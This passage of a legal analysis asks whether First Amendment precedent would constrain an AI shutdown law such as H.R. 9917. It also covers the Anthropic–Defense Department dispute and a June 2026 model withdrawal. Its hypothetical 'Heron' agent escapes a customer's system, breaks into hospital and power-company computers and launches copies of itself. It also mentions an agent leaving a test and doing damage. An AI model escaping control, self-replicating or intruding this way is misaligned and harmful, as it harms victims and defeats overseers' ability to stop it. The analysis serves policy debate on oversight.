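The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model and to new models trained substantially on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who know of the order and act together with them, so it would not bind a stranger independently running a downloaded copy.

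The British clause could reach some of those copies, because a data centre operator can cut off a model on its premises no matter who trained it. The largest models need so many specialised chips that most copies of them probably run in data centres. But smaller models can run on an ordinary computer, and a British minister could not order a data centre in another country to shut down a model.

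## How the First Amendment treats design mandates, and why CALEA never tested it

Nobody appears to have argued in court that CALEA violates the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit's opinions of 2000, 2002 and 2006 discuss no such claim, even though the challengers included the ACLU and EFF, which regularly bring free speech cases.

### What the challengers argued

Park's *Internet Wiretaps* quotes the petition that began the broadband case in October 2005. The challengers said the FCC's order exceeded the agency's statutory authority and was arbitrary, unsupported by substantial evidence and "contrary to law". "Contrary to law" could cover a constitutional violation, but their main brief made no free speech claim.

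After they lost in June 2006, nine of the challengers, including the ACLU and EFF, asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2006), they argued that CALEA exempts the internet and that the FCC had no evidence to justify covering VoIP. The closest they came to a point about expression was mentioning harm to "technical design freedom", which they used to explain why Congress had exempted the internet. They did not claim a constitutional right to design freely. They objected to the capability mandate but accepted that internet companies must obey wiretap orders.

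When law enforcement wanted CALEA to cover more online communication, the ACLU's *The Fourth Amendment is Going Dark* (2011) warned Congress that this would chill First Amendment rights. The ACLU asked readers to imagine a law that put cameras and microphones in every home, for police to use only after showing probable cause. Few people would feel comfortable, even if the police never switched them on. This is a speech objection to the capability itself, whether or not police use it, but nobody seems to have raised it in court.

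### Why nobody raised it

One possible reason is that challenges to FCC orders go directly to a federal appeals court, where a party usually can't raise an argument that the FCC had no opportunity to consider. A challenger that didn't raise speech in its comments to the agency probably couldn't have raised it in court. But speech claims can succeed by this route. U.S. West, a telephone carrier, won on one in August 1999, the month the FCC adopted the punch list. The Tenth Circuit threw out FCC rules on how telephone companies could use customers' records because the agency had not adequately considered the First Amendment.

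Judges also avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, which might explain why a court didn't address a claim a party had raised. In 2000 the challengers won on four punch-list items without needing the Constitution. In 2006 they lost on the statute, so the court would have had to decide any speech claim they had properly raised.

The carriers' role is a better explanation. A telephone company transmits what other people say and doesn't choose among their messages, so requiring it to make its switches tappable doesn't change what the company itself says. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to net neutrality rules partly because the broadband companies covered by the rules acted as conduits for their customers' speech. This argument covers the carriers but not their customers, whose speech a wiretap captures.

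Customers would have had trouble getting a court to hear a challenge to CALEA. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people the Army had watched for political activity said the surveillance system discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected the suit 5–4, because feeling discouraged was no substitute for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court applied similar reasoning to lawyers and journalists who feared the government would intercept their international calls. A telephone user who objected only to wiretap software in a switch would have had an even weaker case.

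*Laird* would not have barred a First Amendment claim by the companies in the broadband case, which had standing because the order applied to them. Courts also often let a business argue that a law violates its customers' speech rights. The challengers more likely relied on statutory arguments because those were their strongest. The statute had an express exemption and a favorable legislative history, and a win would have exempted the whole internet from CALEA. A court would probably have applied intermediate scrutiny to a speech claim, which the government could have satisfied by pointing to its need to carry out warrants.

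A carrier could also have raised the First Amendment as a defence in an enforcement suit, but the Justice Department had brought none by March 2006.

### What the silence is worth as precedent

In *Webster v. Fall* (1925), the Supreme Court held that a decision is not precedent on questions that "merely lurk in the record", which nobody raised and the court did not rule on. Under that rule, the CALEA decisions are precedent on the meaning of call-identifying information and on the FCC's power over broadband, but not on whether a capability mandate violates the First Amendment.

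A government lawyer could also defend CALEA by arguing from long practice, since the law has been in force for more than thirty years. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treated signs advertising a business elsewhere differently from signs on the business's own premises. It gave some weight to the many cities that had long drawn the same line.

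The comparison between CALEA and sign rules is weak. Signs are visible, and advertisers had repeatedly challenged the rules on them, whereas the people wiretap software might affect cannot see it. The practice under CALEA is also narrow, because it concerns companies that carry other people's messages and a function that leaves the service running. The Supreme Court said in a 1970 case about tax exemptions for churches that long use does not create a right to violate the Constitution. CALEA's history is modest evidence that experienced free speech lawyers did not think a claim against this mandate on telephone carriers was worth pressing.

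### Laws that regulate a whole medium

The closest Supreme Court precedent on technical duties for a communications company is *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC*. The case concerned a 1992 law that required cable systems with more than twelve channels to set aside up to a third of them for local broadcast stations. Cable companies argued that the law forced them to carry speech they had not chosen.

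In 1994 the Court agreed that cable companies speak when they select programmes, but it found the law content-neutral because the duty didn't depend on what any station said. It applied intermediate scrutiny and required the government to show that the harm it feared was real and that the law would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The justices sent the case back because the record didn't contain enough evidence.

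The government spent eighteen months building that record, and in 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. About 94.5 per cent of cable systems had not had to drop any programming. The majority asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable conclusions from substantial evidence, not whether it was right that local stations would otherwise fail.

CALEA would probably have passed this test for telephones. Carrying out warrants is an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the 183 instances the FBI reported to Congress were evidence of a real problem, though a poor guide to its size. The exemptions for encryption and information services also limited the burden. The broadband order would have been harder to defend, because the FCC relied mostly on forecasts and many companies said they were already giving police similar help.

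*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) involved a much larger burden. Congress had made it illegal for American companies to distribute, host or update TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court upheld the law without a dissent. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data did not depend on what anyone posted.

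The decision shows that a law can effectively close a medium and still survive intermediate scrutiny. But the Court called its analysis narrow and stressed that a foreign adversary could control the company, an argument the government could not make about an American company. The Court also admitted that it had no clear framework for deciding when a law about something other than speech deserves heightened scrutiny because it falls mainly on speakers. Justice Sotomayor would have held outright that the First Amendment applied.

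### Laws aimed at something else

The draft-card case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), set the usual test for laws that regulate conduct and incidentally restrict speech. The test depends mainly on whether the government would have the same interest if the conduct conveyed no message.

In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the test did not apply. New York law called for year-long closures of buildings used for prostitution. A deputy sheriff had seen sexual activity and solicitation in an adult bookshop near Buffalo, and the owner argued that closing the shop would stop it from selling books. The Court ruled against the owner 6–3, because the prostitution expressed nothing that the First Amendment protects and the law applied equally to buildings that sold no books.

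The Court said the First Amendment would still apply when the government penalises conduct with a significant expressive element, such as burning a draft card, or when a law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, such as a tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. Justice O'Connor added that an official who used the closure law as a pretext for punishing a shop because of its books would face a real First Amendment claim. New York's highest court later protected this shop under the state constitution, so *Arcara* does not always decide the outcome.

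A law that regulates trade in information can still be aimed at speech. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs for use in marketing, and barred drug companies from marketing with them, but let others use the same records for research. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three because it restricted speech by particular speakers for a particular purpose. Vermont argued that it was regulating data as a commodity, but the Court held that creating and sharing information is speech.

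*Arcara* and *Sorrell* point to different results when the product is information, as it is for an AI company. The cases differ in the government's reason for acting. In *Arcara*, the bookshop lost because the state would have closed a laundry for the same conduct. In *Sorrell*, Vermont lost because it objected to what salespeople would do with the records.

### Software as speech

Between 1999 and 2001, three federal appeals courts considered whether publishing software is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in California, brought the first case with EFF's backing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought the second, and film studios brought the third against Eric Corley, a magazine publisher.

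| Case | What the person published or wanted to publish | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | The source code of an encryption program, for which the government required an export licence | Prior restraint | Bernstein won, but the court withdrew the opinion in order to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules |
| *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Encryption programs on a course website | Intermediate scrutiny | The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed |
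| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | DeCSS, a program that removes copy protection from DVDs | Intermediate scrutiny | The court upheld an order against posting the program or knowingly linking to it |

All three courts rejected the argument that code can't be speech because it makes a machine work. Source code, the form that programmers write and read, communicates ideas to other programmers. But the *Junger* and *Corley* courts let the government regulate what a program does, even if that incidentally restricts expression. The *Corley* court thought that the law the film studios relied on targeted the function of unlocking a DVD and would have applied to a device as well as to a program.

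Only *Corley* ended with a ruling that upheld or struck down a law, and *Bernstein* has no force as precedent. *Bernstein* also concerned a licence that a person needed before he could publish. The majority limited its opinion to source code and said that it was not treating all software as expressive. All three litigants wanted others to read their code. Nobody outside a telephone company reads the code in its switch, so the cases only weakly support the claim that CALEA's software is speech. The courts also did not directly address companies that would prefer not to write code.

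### Apple and compelled code

Apple made that argument in February 2016. A federal magistrate judge had ordered it to help the FBI guess the passcode of the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, so the order called for software that would disable this feature, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to produce it.

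Its main argument was that the All Writs Act, which the Supreme Court had used in the New York Telephone case, did not go this far. It also claimed a First Amendment violation in three steps:

1. The software cases hold that code is speech.
2. An order to write code is therefore an order to speak.
3. The government may compel speech only if the order passes strict scrutiny.

Apple added that the order discriminated by viewpoint, because the company would have to write code that contradicted its own beliefs about security.

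The government replied that it wanted Apple to provide a function, not a message to the public. Apple could keep the phone and the software on its own premises, so nobody would read the code or take it as Apple's opinion. The phone would accept only software that Apple had digitally signed, and EFF argued in a brief supporting Apple that the signature amounted to a forced endorsement.

The government had the better argument. Manufacturers write code to comply with rules on car emissions, medical devices and the V-chip, and CALEA itself requires switch makers to supply wiretap features. If all these requirements compelled speech, courts would have to apply their strictest test to much ordinary safety regulation. The cases on compelled speech generally concern messages that an audience will receive, such as a motto on a licence plate. EFF's point about the signature is stronger than the general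 argument, but the signature would have gone to a single phone.

No court decided the matter. The government postponed the hearing the day before it was due and told the court a week later that it had opened the phone with outside help. In a similar dispute in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had already refused to order Apple to help, finding that the All Writs Act did not authorise such an order, and so did not need to rule on speech.

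### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The question of compelled code came up again in 2026, when Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

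At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

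#### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She protected Anthropic's and Amodei's public statements about AI safety, so she did not need to decide whether Claude's code or output was speech.

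A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the penalty would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the penalty. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. The case differs most from *Laird* on this point, because Anthropic faced concrete sanctions that threatened to cripple it and did not have to rely on a general feeling of being watched.

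On the third point, Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. In a four-page memorandum, the department justified the designation partly by citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while similar restrictions were in force, and its record did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. It had also abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but thought a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors went far beyond that. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) had joined EFF, the Cato Institute and others in a brief supporting Anthropic.

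#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, covering the department's own procurement. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy. He also thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude might fail in a critical system, since Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Claude had refused some government users' requests.

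The courts can reach different results without contradicting each other because they applied different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that the law in the California case requires a bad motive on the supplier's part. It held that the law before it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant that Act for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

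The conflict over speech is harder to reconcile, because the two judges drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive in the same dispute. Lin's finding is very persuasive for the government-wide ban, which the President and Hegseth announced in plainly political language. The refused contract term is a more plausible reason for the department's own purchasing decisions, though the memorandum's complaints about the press still count against that explanation.

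The D.C. Circuit's decision may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

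#### The claim Anthropic did not make

*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, argues that refusing a contract is not itself speech, however principled the refusal. It notes a possible exception based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites that expressed views she rejected. Anthropic could perhaps have argued that a custom version of Claude is also bespoke expression, since the company builds its models partly from written material, including a "constitution" of principles. Its complaint did not make that claim, and the post takes no position on whether it would succeed.

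The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. If it had, the First Amendment answer might have depended on what it ordered Anthropic to do. Deleting two restrictions from a contract requires no code. Retraining a model to stop refusing certain requests changes what the model says to users, so that order would be closer to the wedding websites than Apple's passcode software was. Even then, Anthropic would have to show that Claude's answers are Anthropic's own expression.

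### Whether AI output is speech

Courts have barely begun to answer that question. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

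Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Judges have had less trouble when a person uses AI to say something than when a chatbot answers a question in words that nobody chose. Christopher Kohls made a parody of a campaign advertisement with an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He challenged a California law against deceptive election content, and a federal judge in the state struck it down in August 2025. The judge treated the video as Kohls's own speech, as he would have if Kohls had hired an impressionist.

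In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange posts under their own rules. Justice Barrett asked in a concurring opinion whether this would still hold if a company let an AI system decide for itself which posts were hateful. The majority did not decide that question, and no federal appeals court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's own answers are protected speech.

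Scholars divide mainly over whether speech needs a speaker who means something by it. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output, because developers make choices about how a model responds and users have a right to receive information and to use tools for their own expression. Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that developers don't know what a model will say and often disagree with it, so the output communicates nobody's message. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy similarly argue in *Speech Certainty* (2025) that a speaker must know what he is saying when he says it.

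Salib, like Austin and Levy, has the stronger position on developers. A company that trains a model to be polite influences millions of conversations without having any particular one in mind. Their position is less convincing when a company trains a model to refuse a request on principle, because the company then knows the answer and the reason for it.

The argument from users' rights does not need a human speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressees, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any. Someone who asks a chatbot about a war or a medical treatment has a similar interest in the reply. Judge Conway accepted part of this reasoning in *Garcia*, allowing the company to rely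 on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, although she would not yet call that output speech.

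## Applying the precedent to each part of an AI shutdown duty

CALEA and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) both require companies to build a function that an official may later call on, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| Point | CALEA | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Telecommunications carriers, with a supporting duty on their suppliers | Companies that offer AI systems costing more than $100 million in computing to develop, and that earn at least $500 million a year from them |
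| What they must build | The ability to isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to police | The ability to stop a model, end access, suspend particular accounts or use patterns, and shut the system down |
| Who designs it | The carrier, usually following an industry standard; police may not require a specific design | The company, under a Homeland Security rule that may specify the design |
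| Who activates it | A carrier employee, on a court order or other lawful authorisation | The company, on the Secretary's order |
| Prior judicial approval | Normally required, under the wiretap and pen register laws | None; the company can go to the D.C. Circuit afterwards |
| Cost | Carriers pay for newer equipment but can ask the FCC for relief; the government pays for some older equipment or does without | The company pays and cannot ask for relief |
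| Effect on speech | The conversation continues, though fear of a tap may make people guarded | The system's answers stop for the suspended users or for everybody |

No court has considered the bill. Published criticism of it mostly concerns security, official discretion and innovation. The fullest legal analysis of an AI shutdown concerns the Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. Nobody appears to have applied the free speech cases to each part of the bill, so the conclusions here about how a court would rule are inferences from cases about bookshops, cable systems and draft cards.

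### The duty to build the capability

The government's best argument for the duty to build a shutdown switch is that an unused switch restricts no speech. The duty also applies to a covered system regardless of the system's output. Lieu has described his concern as one about conduct, saying in a press release quoted by Reason that "we are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". Brad Carson, president of ARI, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, said advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". Carriers have kept wiretap functions in their switches for decades, and apparently nobody has claimed in court that this violates free speech. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government could point to an important interest and a small burden, because a developer that hosts its own model can usually stop it already.

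A developer would answer that CALEA's quiet history proves little, because carriers transmit other people's words and had little speech of their own to defend, while a developer trains a model that generates words. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI tools "represent the views and choices of their developers". The developer could add that the bill singles out a few large producers of speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, partly because an exemption for small publishers left only a handful of the largest paying it. A $500 million revenue threshold would also confine the duty to a handful of companies.

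The developer's claim to be a speaker is uncertain. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court's *Moody* opinion, which protected social media companies' choices about what to show, did not deal with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A chatbot fits neither description well, because it responds to whatever the user asks but its developer has trained it in how to respond.

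Even if the developer is a speaker, it would probably lose on this part. Minnesota's tax singled out the press, whereas the bill measures a system by the cost of the computing that went into it, so it would measure a model that steers warehouse robots the same way as a chatbot. In *Turner*, the cable case, the Court accepted a law that based the number of channels a company had to give up on the size of its system, not its programmes.

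Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that most current proposals to regulate AI are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, both of which depend on what a model tells people. His argument has little force against the bill's duty to be able to stop a model, because that duty does not depend on what the model says.

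Two other objections are stronger. The first is that developers may train their models to avoid subjects that annoy the officials who can shut those models down. The Cato Institute raises this worry about a different House draft, and proposes that Congress require standards and compliance duties to be content-neutral. In *Laird v. Tatum*, a general fear of government power was not enough to let people the Army had watched sue, so a court would want evidence that developers were training models this way. Congress could avoid most of the problem by adopting Cato's proposal, which would take one sentence.

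The other objection is that the government may not be able to show a real harm that the law would reduce, as *Turner* requires. The FBI gave Congress 183 instances of trouble with wiretaps before CALEA passed, but nobody appears to have published a similar count of AI systems that their developers tried and failed to stop. The Hugging Face breach shows that an agent can leave a test and do damage, but it is weaker evidence that large developers lack an off switch. The government would do better to cite Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June, which supports requiring *selective* controls.

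### The order to stop a whole system

Unlike a wiretap, which covers one suspect's line without interrupting her service, an order to stop a model ends the service for every user, including those with no connection to the danger.

The June order is the best evidence of what this means in practice, although Commerce issued it under export control law and it would probably have fallen outside H.R. 9917. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and that the company withdrew both models within hours. A customer said in a complaint that the time allowed was around 90 minutes, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts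 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

The customer was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Telephone users who object to wiretap software in a switch cannot point to a similar loss, so a shutdown is much easier to challenge in court than CALEA was.

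Legion's reported arguments, like those of CALEA's challengers, were mainly statutory. Legion claimed that the order went beyond the export control laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reports that Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from certain economic sanctions. The essay traces that exemption to First Amendment values. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on these arguments.

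To defend a shutdown under H.R. 9917, the government would rely on *Arcara*, which let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The Secretary could act only after a covered incident and only in proportion to it. The company would also have to tell users about the order as far as practicable, which would make a shutdown harder to misuse in secret than a wiretap, whose target learns of it only later.

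The developer would reply that the order is a prior restraint on everything the model would have said. One official imposes it without a judge, and it has no end date. The Cato Institute made this complaint about the June order, warning that "a decision by one government official can silence entire models".

*Arcara* gives a partial answer. The Court explained that the closure was not a prior restraint because the owner could sell the same books at another address and no official had decided in advance that any book was forbidden. The second point holds for a shutdown that follows a break-in. The first holds only in part. Users can turn to rival models, and the developer can offer an older one, but it cannot offer the stopped model elsewhere.

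#### An order against a model that is breaking into computers

Suppose Heron, an invented model, has 30 million users. A customer asks a Heron agent to tidy up some software. The agent breaks out of the customer's system and starts entering the computers of a hospital billing firm. The Secretary orders the developer to stop inference for Heron until the developer has closed the route the agent used.

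A court that applied the test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, would ask four questions:

1. **Does the government have the power to do this?** Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and a break-in across a national network is well within that power. The agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, outside any test, so the event is a loss-of-control scenario under the bill.
2. **Does the order serve an important interest?** It protects hospitals' computers and patients' records.
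3. **Is that interest unrelated to suppressing speech?** The Secretary would want the same order if the agent never wrote a sentence. Nobody has to read a user's conversation to decide whom the order covers.
4. **Does the order burden substantially more speech than necessary?** This depends on the facts. If the intrusion comes from 12 accounts, the developer could suspend those 12 or disable the agent's network access, and silencing 30 million people would be excessive. If the agent is launching new copies of itself on the developer's servers, and engineers can't tell its requests from anyone else's, a complete stop is probably justified until they can.

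The government should win this case at first, and it might not need the test at all. Under *Arcara*, a court could find that breaking into computers expresses nothing and that the government would treat an ordinary computer worm the same way. The developer could fairly respond that the bookshop's book sales and prostitution were separate activities, whereas Heron produces both the intrusion and a student's history essay by the same process, inference. That shared process doesn't make the intrusion speech, but it makes the intrusion harder to stop without also stopping the essay, which is a reason to look carefully at the fourth question.

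The government's case would weaken over time. Suppose the developer closes the route on the second day and the order is still in force on the twentieth. By then it burdens 30 million people's access to information without protecting any hospital. The developer could argue that the order was no longer proportionate to the incident, and a judge might decide the case on that statutory ground without reaching the constitutional question.

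### The suspension of accounts and use patterns

The bill requires companies to be able to suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk. At first, this part seems closest to CALEA because it can affect one person without affecting others. The government would present it as the more careful alternative to stopping Heron for 30 million users, and the events of June showed how much a developer needs such an alternative.

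The resemblance to a wiretap is weaker than it looks. A judge must find probable cause about a crime on a statutory list before approving a wiretap. The bill requires the Secretary only to identify a risk, which can be that someone will break the company's terms of service. Those terms can forbid lawful speech. For example, a company may decide that its chatbot will not write campaign leaflets, and *Moody* suggests that the Constitution protects some choices of that kind. If an official singles out users who asked for leaflets, the government is enforcing a rule about political speech that it could not have written itself.

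The government could reply that the Secretary can clearly order a suspension only after a covered incident. Before then, a name Homeland Security sends is arguably just a suggestion. But a company that faces fines of up to $2 million a day from the same department might not treat it as optional. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

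Cutting one person off can also burden a lot of speech. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down, without a dissent, a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The state had a strong interest in protecting children, but the law also stopped them from reading the news and looking for work there. A suspended Heron user would lose less because she could use another chatbot. If several developers received the same list of accounts, she might not have that option.

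#### An order against people who asked about a subject

Suppose a different Heron agent damages the control software at a power company, and investigators trace the attack to four accounts. The Secretary orders the developer to suspend every account used in the past 60 days to ask about weaknesses in electrical grid equipment. The order covers 9,000 accounts, including those of engineering students, reporters and the power company's own security staff.

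The order easily passes the first two *O'Brien* questions because a covered incident has occurred and the government is unlikely to have a more important interest than protecting the power supply.

The order fails the third part of the *O'Brien* test, which requires that the government's interest be unrelated to suppressing expression. Officials can tell whom the order covers only by looking at what people asked, and a user who asked about weaknesses in bicycle locks keeps her account. The order is therefore content-based, so *O'Brien* no longer applies and the government must satisfy strict scrutiny.

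The interest is compelling, but the order is not narrowly drawn. It suspends 8,996 people who had nothing to do with the attack, and they can no longer use Heron for French homework or tax questions, as well as for grid equipment. The Secretary could have suspended the four accounts and asked the developer to make Heron refuse requests for working attack code. Investigators could have sought warrants for anyone else they suspected.

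The order also resembles a prior restraint, because it blocks these people's future questions because of their past ones. The bill sets no conditions for lifting a suspension, so a user might have to satisfy an official before she could return. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), a federal district court in California held that requiring a licence for speech about encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, which gave him a clearer claim than a chatbot user has. But in *Lamont*, the Supreme Court protected people who only wanted to receive foreign propaganda by mail.

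The government's best precedent here is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court allowed Congress to make it a crime to give expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even on peaceful methods, although the law depended on what the speaker taught. If the Secretary had suspended such a group's accounts, *Holder* might well save the order. *Holder* does not help the government with the students and reporters, because the Court stressed that the law covered only people who worked in coordination with a listed group.

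The order would survive if it instead covered accounts whose agents had sent attack traffic to the power company. Officials would then be choosing users by what their agents *did*, and *O'Brien* would apply again. The bill permits both versions because it doesn't define "use pattern", a term that covers both sending 5,000 automated requests a minute and repeatedly asking about a political party. Congress could limit the term to technical behaviour, which would remove the most obvious unconstitutional use of this power and take little useful authority from the government.

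### The power to redefine who is covered

CALEA is a good precedent for letting an agency extend a capability mandate to new kinds of company. The U.S. Congress expressly gave the FCC the power to add services and to exempt whole classes of carrier. Judge Sentelle relied on the power to add services when he upheld the broadband order in 2006, and courts still respect such clear grants after *Loper Bright*. A similar power would be useful for AI, which is changing faster than telephone service was. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls revenue and computing power poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. The article gives this as a reason to reject the bill, but if the measures are poor, that is also a reason to let an agency correct them.

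Before the FCC could add a service under CALEA, it had to make specific findings, which the challengers in 2006 could dispute. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider national security, the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology, how developers release model weights, and any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant, but it does not require the Secretary to make any particular finding.

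This matters more because officials have not settled what makes a model dangerous enough to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches. Officials could act only when a model adds something that adversaries cannot get elsewhere, or they could act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, even if rival models have it too. He observes that the second approach is easier to administer and could cover nearly every leading model. The government already tests these models, but it has published no standard that links a test result to a restriction, and H.R. 9917 would not require one.

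Wide discretion is a particular problem when the law affects speech. Courts have struck down permit systems for marches and news racks because officials had no standards to follow, and an official without standards can punish a critic while giving some other reason. A developer would remind the court of how the Defense Department treated Anthropic. If the Secretary of Homeland Security lowered the revenue threshold from $500 million to $20 million in the month after a small company's chatbot became popular for mocking the President, the rule would look neutral, and the company would struggle to prove that it was meant as punishment.

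The government could reply that the power is narrower than it seems. The Secretary would have to act by rule, which normally means public notice, a chance to comment and reasons that a court can review. The D.C. Circuit sent four punch-list items back to the FCC in 2000 because the agency had not given adequate reasons. The bill also lets the Secretary only "update" the definitions. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court read a power to "modify" telephone regulation as allowing moderate but not fundamental changes, and a court might read "update" in the same way. Under that reading, the Secretary could raise the computing threshold as costs fall but probably could not extend the law to every company that runs a chatbot.

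That reply is enough to keep a court from striking down the provision in the abstract, though a court could still reject a particular rule. The more serious concern is that the bill gives one department roles that CALEA divided. Under CALEA, the FBI wanted the capability, industry wrote the standard, the FCC settled disputes, a judge approved each tap and a carrier's employee turned it on. Under H.R. 9917, Homeland Security decides who is covered, writes the technical rule, identifies risky users, orders the shutdown, hears the first appeal and sets the fine.

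### What CALEA's safeguards would change

Congress could copy several safeguards from CALEA and the wiretap laws into the bill. Some would make the bill more likely to survive a free-speech challenge, while others would mostly help with security or cost.

| Safeguard in the wiretap laws or CALEA | Version for an AI shutdown law | Effect on the speech analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A judge approves each wiretap in advance, or within 48 hours in an emergency | A judge approves each stop on the same timetable | Answers much of the prior restraint objection and shortens mistaken stops |
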